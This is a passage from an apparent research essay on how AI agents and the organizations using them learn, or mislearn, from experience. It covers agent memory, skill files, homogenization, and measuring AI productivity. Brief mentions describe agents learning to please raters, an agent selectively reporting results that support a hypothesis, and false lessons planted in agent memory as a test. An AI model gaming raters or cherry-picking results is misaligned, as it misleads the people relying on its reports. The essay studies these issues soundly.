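Three of the models never made the mistake, while Qwen made it in almost two out of five worlds. Each model read only lessons it had written, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons or relies on them too heavily. A company could test this by having one model read another's lessons.

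The single instruction did better overall, but it changed two things at once, and neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much. The experiment was also an easy test for both remedies, because none of the failures came from a broken tool. An instruction that encourages agents to change nothing might keep them from noticing when a tool has broken, which would be the drawback of slower learning that Denrell and March described.

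Some models that resisted bad orders still followed misleading lessons. Kimi K3 never obeyed the order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 almost never did, but both followed misleading lessons in more than a tenth of cases. A security test that plants false orders in an agent's memory would have missed this weakness in both models.

One such lesson does modest harm in practice. In the sample world, choosing the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time would cause about three extra failures per hundred runs, and choosing it at Qwen's rate would cause about nine. The harm would be greater if the lesson stayed in memory and kept affecting later choices.

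### More experience, same mistake

Luck averages out over enough runs, but a misread cause does not. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines agents whose memories contain spurious correlations, meaning patterns that are real in the record but do not reflect cause and effect. It distinguishes three sources:

- The record may include a common cause that the agent overlooks. In a set of household tasks, jobs that involve heating food both bring up memories that mention a microwave and require a trip to the microwave. The agent learns to go there whenever a memory mentions one, whatever the job.
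- The common cause may be missing from the record. A customer's unstated preference, for instance, can affect both what the agent stores and which action turns out to be right.
- The system may select what it stores in a way that creates a pattern. Suppose it keeps only successful runs, and a run succeeds if the task is easy or the agent double-checks its work. Among the stored runs, those without double-checking will all be easy tasks, so double-checking will look like a sign of difficulty.

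The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models on four sets of tasks, some of which they built to trigger these patterns. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, adding memory raised accuracy on ordinary household tasks from 51.9 percent to between 63.7 and 86.2 percent, depending on the system. But it also made the agent rely more often on misleading patterns that came from an unrecorded cause, from 7.3 percent of cases to between 61.8 and 77.4 percent. The most accurate system on these tasks was also misled most often.

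This is plausible because the systems retrieve both useful and misleading entries by how closely they match the current task. One bad retrieval could also lower accuracy for several later steps, although agents sometimes partly recovered. The rates are weak evidence about everyday work, where such traps are presumably rarer than in a test designed around them.

The researchers' remedy, CAMEL, works on the numerical form in which a system stores each entry. When the system writes an entry, CAMEL removes the part that merely reflects the shared context. It also gives a lower rank during retrieval to entries whose relevance depends on that context. CAMEL reduced reliance on all three kinds of pattern, while ordinary performance stayed the same or improved.

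### False beliefs in an agent's own notes

The researchers in those tests supplied the misleading patterns, but in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let agents find patterns themselves. They placed 13 copies of an agent called Eko, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate simulated islands with blocks, a rock and a ring. For 30 hours the agents had no assigned goal. Every hour, each island reset and its agent lost its working context but kept its notes.

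The researchers then gave each agent one hour for each of four tasks and compared the results with those of 13 new agents that had no notes. The experienced agents generally did better. Eight of the 13 built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the new agents. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. In a contest to build the tallest tower, the groups did about equally well, but two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any new agent.

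Agent 7, one of the weaker builders, had written the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the agent five more times, its towers became significantly taller. The same method confirmed that true notes help agents build. Agent 2 knew how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, and after the researchers erased that knowledge, it built an average of two towers instead of six.

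Agent 12 was the only one of the 13 agents that never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it never got onto a raised platform. It spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, making a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Its activity was constant and varied, but none of it could teach the agent to climb.

The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, but some did correct themselves. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded, which helped it reach the highest point. Another agent checked its own juggling record, found that the throws had been too quick to count as real catches, and canceled the record. At other times, the agents accepted a theory too easily. One decided that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics.

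Different agents held different false beliefs, so Cloos and colleagues suggest that sharing notes could help. It probably would if the agents compared evidence. But if they only copied one another's conclusions, one agent's mistake, such as throwing its blocks, could spread to the rest.

Written notes have a big advantage over human memory, because a company can delete a belief from a copy of an agent and see whether the copy does better, which it can't do with a manager. But somebody has to suspect the belief first, and the researchers could recognize this one because they knew how the island worked.

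### Keeping more than one explanation

Another approach is to store an agent's uncertainty along with its conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls an outside service, gets no reply several times and records that the service has failed. It then stops calling, so it never finds out that the service was only limiting traffic temporarily. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would store both explanations, each with a score, and show both to the agent later.

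When new evidence supports an explanation, its score rises according to

new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

Evidence of strength 0.5 raises a score of 0.7 to 0.85. The system caps scores at 0.99 and cuts a score to 0.25 when evidence supports a rival explanation.

On household tasks, agents with BeliefMem succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.0 percent for agents with the next-best memory system and 22.4 percent for agents without memory. When Liao and colleagues made BeliefMem store single conclusions, the success rate fell to 28.7 percent. They also planted false conclusions in the memory, and BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions.

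Liao and colleagues note that the scores are a language model's estimates of confidence, not calibrated probabilities, so an explanation scored 0.9 does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The formula also treats each observation as separate evidence. If one brief outage causes five failed calls, the agent may count the outage five times and become almost certain that the service is dead.

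Recording uncertainty also helps only if the agent acts on it. An agent that gives a service a 30 percent chance of working may still choose another every time, and its estimate will then never change. Denrell's result implies that some bias remains even if the agent keeps calling the service, but less often. BeliefMem would work better with a rule that makes the agent occasionally retry options it has been avoiding, especially those it has tried only a few times.

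### Lessons that accumulate

The models in Nakayashiki's study read a single lesson once and never ran a tool. A tool that works 85 percent of the time fails about once in seven runs, so an agent that used it regularly would collect many lessons from chance failures and even more from successes. These lessons might cancel out, or a single bad one might lead the agent to avoid the tool and miss the later successes. Researchers have not yet followed agents as they use tools of known reliability, draw lessons from the results, and decide whether to use those tools again.

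Such an experiment should include some tools that really break, since otherwise the agent slowest to abandon a tool would look best. It should also include people, because these studies don't show whether agents learn more or less from luck than the staff they would replace. Baron and Hershey's students judged other people's decisions and did not choose tools themselves. The three models that never followed a misleading lesson had a long, reliable log, and people might also do well with one.

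Companies often lack the evidence to tell skill from luck. A sales agent may have only twelve past deals to learn from, all in different markets, and no record of the deals it did not pursue. Managers or raters must also judge what counts as a success, but managers may misread their own results, and an agent can learn to please raters.

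## Do organizations that use agents stop trying alternatives?

A company can interpret every result correctly and still get stuck with an inferior method because it is more skilled at that method than at the alternatives. Companies fell into this competency trap long before they had AI. In *Why Successful Companies Fail*, Kim gives the example of Polaroid, which kept investing in film-based instant cameras, failed to adapt when digital cameras appeared and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Agents could make this trap harder to leave by improving the old method, or easier by helping people learn a new one.

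### How long a better routine takes to win

Suppose a company's present routine pays 60 per use. A new routine could pay 100 at full skill, but the staff start at 40 percent, so the first use pays only 40. Each use then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full skill, so after n uses the new routine pays

100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ)

The new routine's payoff reaches 60.6 after four uses, and from then on it is better than the old routine. If agents raise the old routine's payoff to 80 and do nothing for the new one, the new routine needs 11 uses to overtake it. If agents also speed up learning, so that each use closes three tenths of the gap, the new routine again needs only four uses.

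| | Old routine pays | Gap closed per use | Uses before the new routine pulls ahead | Loss up to that point | Uses needed to recover the loss and break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 60 | One tenth | 4 | 46 | 10 |
| Agents improve the old routine | 80 | One tenth | 11 | 192 | 29 |
| Agents also speed up learning | 80 | Three tenths | 4 | 72 | 10 |

Agents help the company learn the new routine faster, but switching still loses more at first, because each clumsy early attempt now takes the place of a better old routine. The company loses 72 before the new routine does better than the old one, compared with 46 before it had agents. The trap is milder, though, because a company that never switches gives up only 20 per use if the old routine yields 80, compared with 40 if it yields 60.

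Agents could also raise the staff's starting skill. If an agent that has learned the new routine's manual lets staff start at 70 percent, the new routine overtakes the old one's payoff of 80 after four uses, even at the slow rate of learning. If they start above 80 percent, the first trial already gives better results than the old routine, so there is no trap.

According to Levitt and March, fast learning among routines makes a trap more likely, while fast learning within a new routine makes it less likely. Suppose the company has an old routine that yields 80 and gives any new one five trials. If it judges the new routine by the fifth trial, it switches when learning within the routine is fast (85.6) but not when it is slow (60.6). If it judges by the average of all five trials, it rejects the new routine in both cases (66.7 and 50.9).

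Agents make it easy to run a five-trial comparison in an afternoon and act on the result, which is fast learning among routines. The same agents might run thirty trials on test data at little expense, so the company could judge the new routine after the clumsy phase. In Kim's simulation, which contains no AI, spending on research earlier and having autonomous divisions substantially lowered a firm's risk of collapse. A plausible reason is that an autonomous division can keep practicing without having to beat the old business every quarter.

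### Procedures that companies write for agents

The arithmetic depends on skill growing with use, which doesn't happen automatically for agents. The language model usually stays the same from one job to the next, so an agent gets better at a company's routine only if a person or the agent writes down lessons from the last job. A common format is the skill file, a document with instructions and sometimes code for one kind of task, which an agent opens when that task comes up.

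The case for such files is strong. An agent that doesn't know a company's conventions guesses, an engineer corrects it, and the same thing happens with the next convention. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 skill files that Yahoo wrote to prevent this. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week on existing work. These estimates don't show whether anyone still looks for a better way to do that work.

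Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested two coding agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google, on three sets of tasks. The agents worked with no file, with a file distilled from five earlier successful runs, or with one distilled from five earlier failed runs. Files from successful runs raised the success rate in all six comparisons, by 11 to 29 percentage points, while files from failed runs lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points.

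This could deepen a competency trap. A company has many successful runs of its present routine and few or none of a new one, so its first files would improve the old routine and might make the new one worse. When only one of the five runs had succeeded, the file still beat having no file in all six comparisons, though only barely in one. A company could therefore avoid much of the harm by waiting for a first success before writing the file. The experiment used matching tasks, where a record of past practice should help most.

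The way these files help is more worrying for exploration. In 65.7 percent of the skill-file cases that Jiang and colleagues analyzed, the file mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps. It supplied a missing fact in only 4.5 percent. Skill files thus work largely by reducing variation in how agents do a task, but organizations also find better methods by chance through that variation.

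*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that curated files raised success rates on one benchmark by 16.2 percentage points, while files that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Companies therefore cannot count on agents to write better files. If they have their experts write them instead, the files will mostly record what those experts do now.

Old files also tend to stay. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems explicitly retire outdated procedures, and that they generally don't check a stored procedure before relying on it. Agents may also overlook a new file among the old ones. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 5 files to 100, the intended files fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent of those the agents used. Task success hardly changed, because related files often helped too. But agents get little practice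 with a better procedure if they rarely open it.

### Exploring where no procedure exists

Defenders of skill files can reply that agents still explore when they have no procedure to follow, and that stored procedures leave them more time to explore. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) describes an agent that investigates an unfamiliar setting, carries out its task, then reviews its records and stores what it learned as a skill. The agent uses that skill to guide its next exploration. If it already has a skill for the job, it adds its findings to that skill instead of starting a new one.

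Agents that reuse their procedures can also drop one that does harm. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra dug a descending staircase by hand in a simulated world, wrote a procedure for cutting one step in any direction, and used it 60 times. The same agent switched off an inherited procedure after tracing a death in lava to that procedure.

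That correction followed a spectacular failure. A competency trap involves no such failure, because a routine that yields 80 still works even when another would yield 100. The study also shows that the benefit of shared memory depends on someone first making the discovery. New agents almost always succeeded if the memory they received recorded where to find the ore they needed, but they did no better than agents with no memory if it dated from before that discovery.

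Most of an established company's recurring work already has a procedure, so agents that explore only when there isn't one would not try alternatives for that work. A company could have agents do one job in twenty without the procedure file and compare the results. It would have to continue this for a while, because a few bad trials could otherwise lead it to abandon a good alternative (the hot stove effect).

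### Does AI make work more alike?

An organization also finds alternatives when many people do the same job in different ways. Early experiments suggested that AI reduces this variety. In 2024 Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model, and their stories scored higher for creativity but were more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled the earlier experiments and found that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. However, only six of the 127 results measured diversity.

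Later work has found that much depends on which part of the job people hand over. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked without AI, some received ideas from it, and some thought of their own metaphor and used AI only for the explanation. The researchers then measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the center of its group, so a higher number means more similar metaphors:

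| | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but their similarity changed little when AI only refined the explanations. Non-native speakers had started with more varied metaphors, and most of that extra variety disappeared when AI supplied the ideas. When Dong and Yakura measured the explanations along with the metaphors, the texts became more alike in both AI groups, so refinement standardized the wording but not the ideas.

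Independent evaluators gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had received ideas from AI. Each writer thus has a reason to use AI ideas, even though doing so narrows the group's range. March's slow learners were in a similar position, since their slow learning helped the organization but did little for them.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on product development, found that professionals who used AI produced more balanced solutions whatever their background. Balance may improve each solution, but if an engineer and a marketer used to propose very different things, a company that now gets a balanced proposal from both has fewer distinct proposals to choose from.

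A company can deliberately counteract the narrowing. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) ran eight studies of AI ideas for new products. They brought diversity almost to the human level by pooling ideas from several vendors' models, varying the instructions and assigning the models different personas. Asking for many more ideas also steadily improved coverage, and this costs almost nothing. Dong and Yakura had less success with personas built from their writers' real backgrounds. The best model reached only 75.3 percent of the diversity of people working without AI. The tasks and measures differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

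In most such experiments, a person stays responsible for the whole task and AI makes suggestions, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out. Agents often do the whole task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyze 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already studied this question with the same data.

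The agents used a range of methods. Codex's choices were about as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code ran 1,058 analyses, nearly three times as many as Codex. Their estimates mostly resembled the human ones. Some details varied less. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs, and both agents seemed to construct a combined measure of public support more uniformly than people did.

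This is the best evidence here against the claim that agents all work the same way, but every run started without any memory of the others. Agents that share a skill file for the analysis would probably vary less. Variety is also of limited use unless someone decides in advance how to judge the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports supporting the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent, although its estimates hardly changed.

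### What programmers leave to the model

The same division between ideas and details appears outside the laboratory, in contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs from 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs set a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, but the habit spread much faster after ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs that set a seed used 42.

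Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts also became more alike, but the overall approach to the problem did not become more alike over time. Burtch suggests that this is because contestants specify the approach themselves and leave the rest to the model. One sign of a wider effect is that approaches were slightly more similar, by one of two measures, in contests where more of the code comments seemed to come from AI.

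Kaggle also rewards people for being different, because a contestant who does what everyone else does is unlikely to win. But an employee who only wants a bug fixed may not care how it gets fixed. Burtch expects approaches to converge too when people let the model choose them, as companies often do when they give an agent a whole job.

### When companies learn from one another

The same problem can affect a whole industry. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates 100 firms with 48 interdependent yes-or-no choices over 400 rounds. The setup is much like that of their study of social imitation. A firm that gets stuck either copies part of the best firm it can observe or picks the best-fitting practice from the shared catalog, which the program keeps rebuilding from what leading firms have in common.

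Firms become more alike whether they copy the best peer or choose from the catalog, but copying makes them alike faster. Over the last 200 rounds, the share of distinct combinations fell from about 0.98 in both cases, by 0.140 with copying and by 0.060 with the catalog. The firms with the catalog had no detectable advantage halfway through, but by the end they had found better solutions. The two groups differed both in their source and in how they chose, so the comparison can't show which difference preserved more variety.

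Choosing carefully helps little once firms have become alike. Being able to compare ten candidates instead of one improved the best solution found by 0.0091 in the most varied industry and by 0.0004 in the most uniform one, on a scale where the best firms reached about 0.7.

However, more variety is not always a good sign. When Almirall and Tucci forced firms to adopt whichever practice was most popular, the best solution got worse by 0.0099, yet two firms differed on an average of 22.6 choices instead of 18.1, because each repaired a poor fit in its own way. A head office that counts how many methods its branches use could mistake such repairs for exploration.

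In some runs, the program redrew all the payoffs after 200 rounds, as if the market had suddenly changed. Immediately afterward, 93.4 percent of the practices in the catalog were still common enough among leading firms to stay in it, but choosing among them was now hardly better than making a random change of the same size. The practices also differed less in their value to a given firm, varying only 58.1 percent as much as before. Their popularity did not reveal the problem because firms had not yet had time to abandon them.

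The catalog recovered most of its value within about 20 rounds because the program kept rebuilding it. When the program deliberately retained old entries, the average firm did slightly better in an unchanged market (by 0.0013) and worse after a complete change (by 0.0038). A company that keeps skill files because agents often open them runs a similar risk and would do better to retest them. Almirall and Tucci present generative AI as an analogy and do not test it.

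The complete change had one benefit, in the most uniform industry, where it freed firms that had run out of improvements and the best solution rose from 0.7108 to 0.7160. In the most varied industry, the best solution fell from 0.7402 to 0.7317, which was still higher than in the most uniform industry.

### What adopters have done so far

Most data on adopters concern older AI or assistants rather than agents, but they do show whether organizations narrowed their search. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) compared listed American firms that had installed AI products with firms that had not yet installed them, using patents filed between 2011 and 2021. After adoption, a larger share of a firm's patents built on its own existing technology, which is exploitation. But its patents also became more original and drew on more distant fields.

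So these firms seem to have widened their search while also making more use of what they knew. AI may be only part of the reason, because adopters also hired more first-time inventors and formed larger teams with broader skills. In March's simulation, newcomers alone could have that effect.

In science, AI use is associated with gains for individual researchers and a narrower range of topics overall. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Yet papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of subfields. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrated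 on topics with plentiful data, and that a topic's original impact and funding priority had almost no effect on this concentration.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, found a more favorable result in over a million papers. Those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a measure that combines novelty with later citations. Both findings can be true, because papers can combine ideas in unusual ways and still crowd into the same topics. Both are limited evidence about agents, because Hao and colleagues mostly cover earlier machine learning, and Ding and colleagues needed ten years of citations for part of their measure.

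The clearest evidence that generative AI widens search comes from programmers. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI led programmers to experiment with software libraries they had not used before, and to combine libraries in ways no one had before. This fits the competency trap model, because an assistant that can already write code for a library raises the programmer's starting skill, and a test run quickly shows whether the code works.

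Rewards in other fields may favor safer choices. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined grant proposals from two large American universities. Proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with high use of language models were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, but there was no such difference at the National Science Foundation. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted NIH proposals tend to be less distinct from earlier research. Reviewers may simply have liked the clearer writing, but applicants who copy what gets funded could still propose more conventional work.

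Investors seem to worry that startups using AI will build similar products. Impink and Wright found in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools* that software startups using generative AI for product development raised 15 percent less money than comparable startups, especially where many competitors used it in similar ways. But startups aiming at broad markets raised 30 percent more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. Funding is only an indirect measure of how distinctive a product is.

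Direct evidence on companies' product ranges is weaker. Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*, surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia and linked the use of AI for experimentation to better innovation. The executives reported both measures themselves, so the survey doesn't show whether their companies tried more products than they would have without AI.

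The available figures on suppliers are about suppliers of AI. Almirall and Tucci cite a 2024 report by Britain's competition regulator, which identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six developers of large general-purpose models. The regulator warned that dependence on so few providers could reduce choice and innovation.

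## Can companies tell whether AI is helping them?

Using AI agents is a new routine, and a company has to judge whether it works. Managers can misread a lucky or unlucky run, just as agents can. Superstitious learning about AI is especially likely when results would have been good whatever the company did, or when several things changed at once.

### When success proves little

Suppose a firm meets its sales target in 90 percent of quarters without agents. The managers think agents are equally likely to raise that to 95 percent or to make no difference. The firm then uses agents for a year and meets its target in all four quarters.

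A perfect year has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 0.815, if the agents help and 0.9⁴, or 0.656, if they don't. The chance that they help is therefore

0.815 / (0.815 + 0.656) = 0.55

So a perfect year should raise the managers' confidence that the agents help only from 50 to 55 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would need 41 good quarters in a row, or more than ten years. A missed quarter is stronger evidence than a good one, because it is twice as likely if the agents make no difference as if they help. It takes about 13 good quarters to offset one missed quarter.

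A firm that usually misses its sales target can learn whether agents help much faster than one that usually hits it. If helpful agents would raise the struggling firm's success rate from 30 to 60 percent, four good quarters in a row should raise its confidence that they help from 50 to 94 percent. The prosperous firm will probably feel surer, though it has far less reason to. It could learn more by looking at how much it sold, because recording only whether it hit the target discards most of the information. Lowering the target after bad results makes it even harder to tell whether agents help.

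### Several changes at once

Suppose a firm's support department adopts agents in the same quarter in which its sales department introduces a new bonus. Profit depends on both:

| | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 100 | 97 |
| Agents | 104 | 101 |

Profit rises from 100 to 101, and both departments can claim success, but the agents added 4 and the bonus cost 3. If the departments had made their changes one at a time, the firm would have seen profit rise and then fall, and would have dropped the bonus.

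In *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (1987), Pertti Lounamaa and March simulated a team whose members adjust at the same time, so each member's results partly reflect what the others have changed. Having members adjust one at a time helps, but it takes longer. A company that introduces AI often reorganizes, retrains and cuts staff in the same year, which can make it hard to tell whether the AI is helping.

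Even outside investigators with good access struggle to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations.

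### Banks that grew confident

Managers overrated what they had learned long before they had AI. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, studied American banks that bought other banks. Zollo surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in 1996 and got 51 replies. The main analysis covers 167 acquisitions by 29 banks between 1986 and 1995, and uses these measures:

- For perceived success, managers rated each past deal on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo took the share of a bank's earlier deals that they rated "OK" or "great".
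- For actual performance, Zollo took the buyer's stock return over the three years after a deal, compared with companies of similar size and similar market value relative to book value.
- For experience, Zollo counted the bank's earlier acquisitions.

The correlation between the managers' ratings of their deals and the deals' stock returns was only 0.063. The more of its earlier deals a bank considered successful, the worse its next one did. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain this pattern, but it does not obviously explain why the pattern grew stronger as banks made more acquisitions. Experience by itself did not detectably improve results.

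*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009) argues that rare and complex decisions are especially prone to superstitious learning because their results are hard to judge. In Levitt and March's examples, only the cause of a result is unclear, but here the result is unclear too. After a merger, the acquired bank's results are absorbed into the buyer's accounts, so managers can hardly tell whether the deal went well. They then tend to treat the number of deals they have done as a measure of their skill. Zollo concludes that their confidence had grown faster than their competence, and calls this a confidence trap.

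Written procedures and varied experience both reduced the effect. Zollo measured written procedures by counting a bank's acquisition manuals, checklists, planning models and similar tools. In banks one standard deviation above the average on this count, past success no longer hurt the next deal. Banks whose earlier purchases had ranged from very profitable to unprofitable also suffered less than banks that had always bought the same kind. Skill files may make agents repeat an inferior method, but written procedures seem to have helped the banks, perhaps because writing them made managers compare deals and explain what had gone wrong.

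Zollo inferred managers' confidence from ratings they gave in 1996, often years after the deal. A three-year stock return also reflects everything else the bank did, including its other acquisitions. A manager who calls a merger "great" may mean that the computer systems worked on the first day, which has little to do with shareholders' returns. So the study is good evidence that the ratings were a poor guide to financial results, but weaker evidence about what the managers felt.

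More experience may eventually help. Kim et al. (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, argue that a firm's own success misleads it until it has accumulated enough experience of success. Zollo's banks apparently had not reached that point, and most companies have done far fewer AI projects than these banks had done deals.

### Developers who felt faster

The best-known evidence of such a gap for AI comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

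| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The measured slowdown had a wide margin of error, from 2 to 39 percent, but even the low end is far from what the developers believed. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20 percent of the time must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

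The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. But they couldn't compare the same task done with and without AI, and neither can a manager who reviews an AI project. Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

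The slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) reported estimates that pointed toward a speedup. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

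A newer pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program run faster with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast with the better model. The pilot didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

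So the sign of the effect has probably changed since early 2025, but the finding about self-assessment has held up better. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

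People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which freelance programmers finished a small standard task 56 percent faster with AI but guessed the gain was about 35 percent. Still, overestimating seems more common. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found that positive effects appear more often in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

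### What the company counts

Even an objective measurement can mislead if it captures the wrong stage of the work. Wittig found 187 measures of productivity in the literature, and a typical study uses five of them. A company has nearly as many to choose from, and its conclusions depend on which ones it picks.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed software from the first line of code to its release. With AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. AI adoption was also associated with more new releases in popular app stores, but not with a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Managers who count code could report a gain six times as large as managers who count releases, and managers who count downloads might report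 none. The researchers attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, which resembles the reviewers' work in Wang's bottleneck example.

Even careful managers can become convinced that they are learning before anyone knows whether the company is better off. They see a count of code changes every day, and it rises after the company buys the tools, but download figures arrive late and depend on many other things.

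### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying and reselling homes in 2018, using software to estimate what each home would sell for. According to its letter to shareholders for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter, more than twice as many as in the quarter before, and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it decided to close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

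Zillow had expanded after a period of good results in a market where prices were rising fast. In such a market, a wrong forecast can look like a success. If the software predicts that a home will resell for $300,000 and it sells for $320,000, the $20,000 error appears in the accounts as extra profit. People call the forecast wrong only when it misses in the other direction and the error appears as a loss. Zillow also made other changes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had deliberately raised its offers in 2021 to buy more homes.

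The expansion looks at least partly superstitious, because profits in a boom were weak evidence that Zillow could price homes in other conditions. But the letter does not reveal what managers believed when they expanded, and they may have understood the risks. Closing the business was an ordinary correction, made quickly. Zillow said home prices had proved far less predictable than it expected. Levitt and March observed that leaders often blame outside forces for a failure, but Zillow's explanation has some support. Opendoor, a rival that stayed in the business, lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022 after the market turned.

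### Klarna's customer service

The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents, satisfied customers as well as people did, and settled requests in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

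Klarna's announcement does not mention a randomized comparison, and without one the drop from 11 minutes to 2 is hard to interpret. Suppose two thirds of requests are easy and take 2 minutes whoever handles them, while the rest are difficult and take 20. The average is 8 minutes. If the assistant takes all the easy requests, its average is 2 minutes, so it appears four times as fast as the old system even though no request is handled faster. Getting the easier requests can also raise its satisfaction scores. Klarna also shrank from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, so it is hard to tell how much of its savings came from the assistant.

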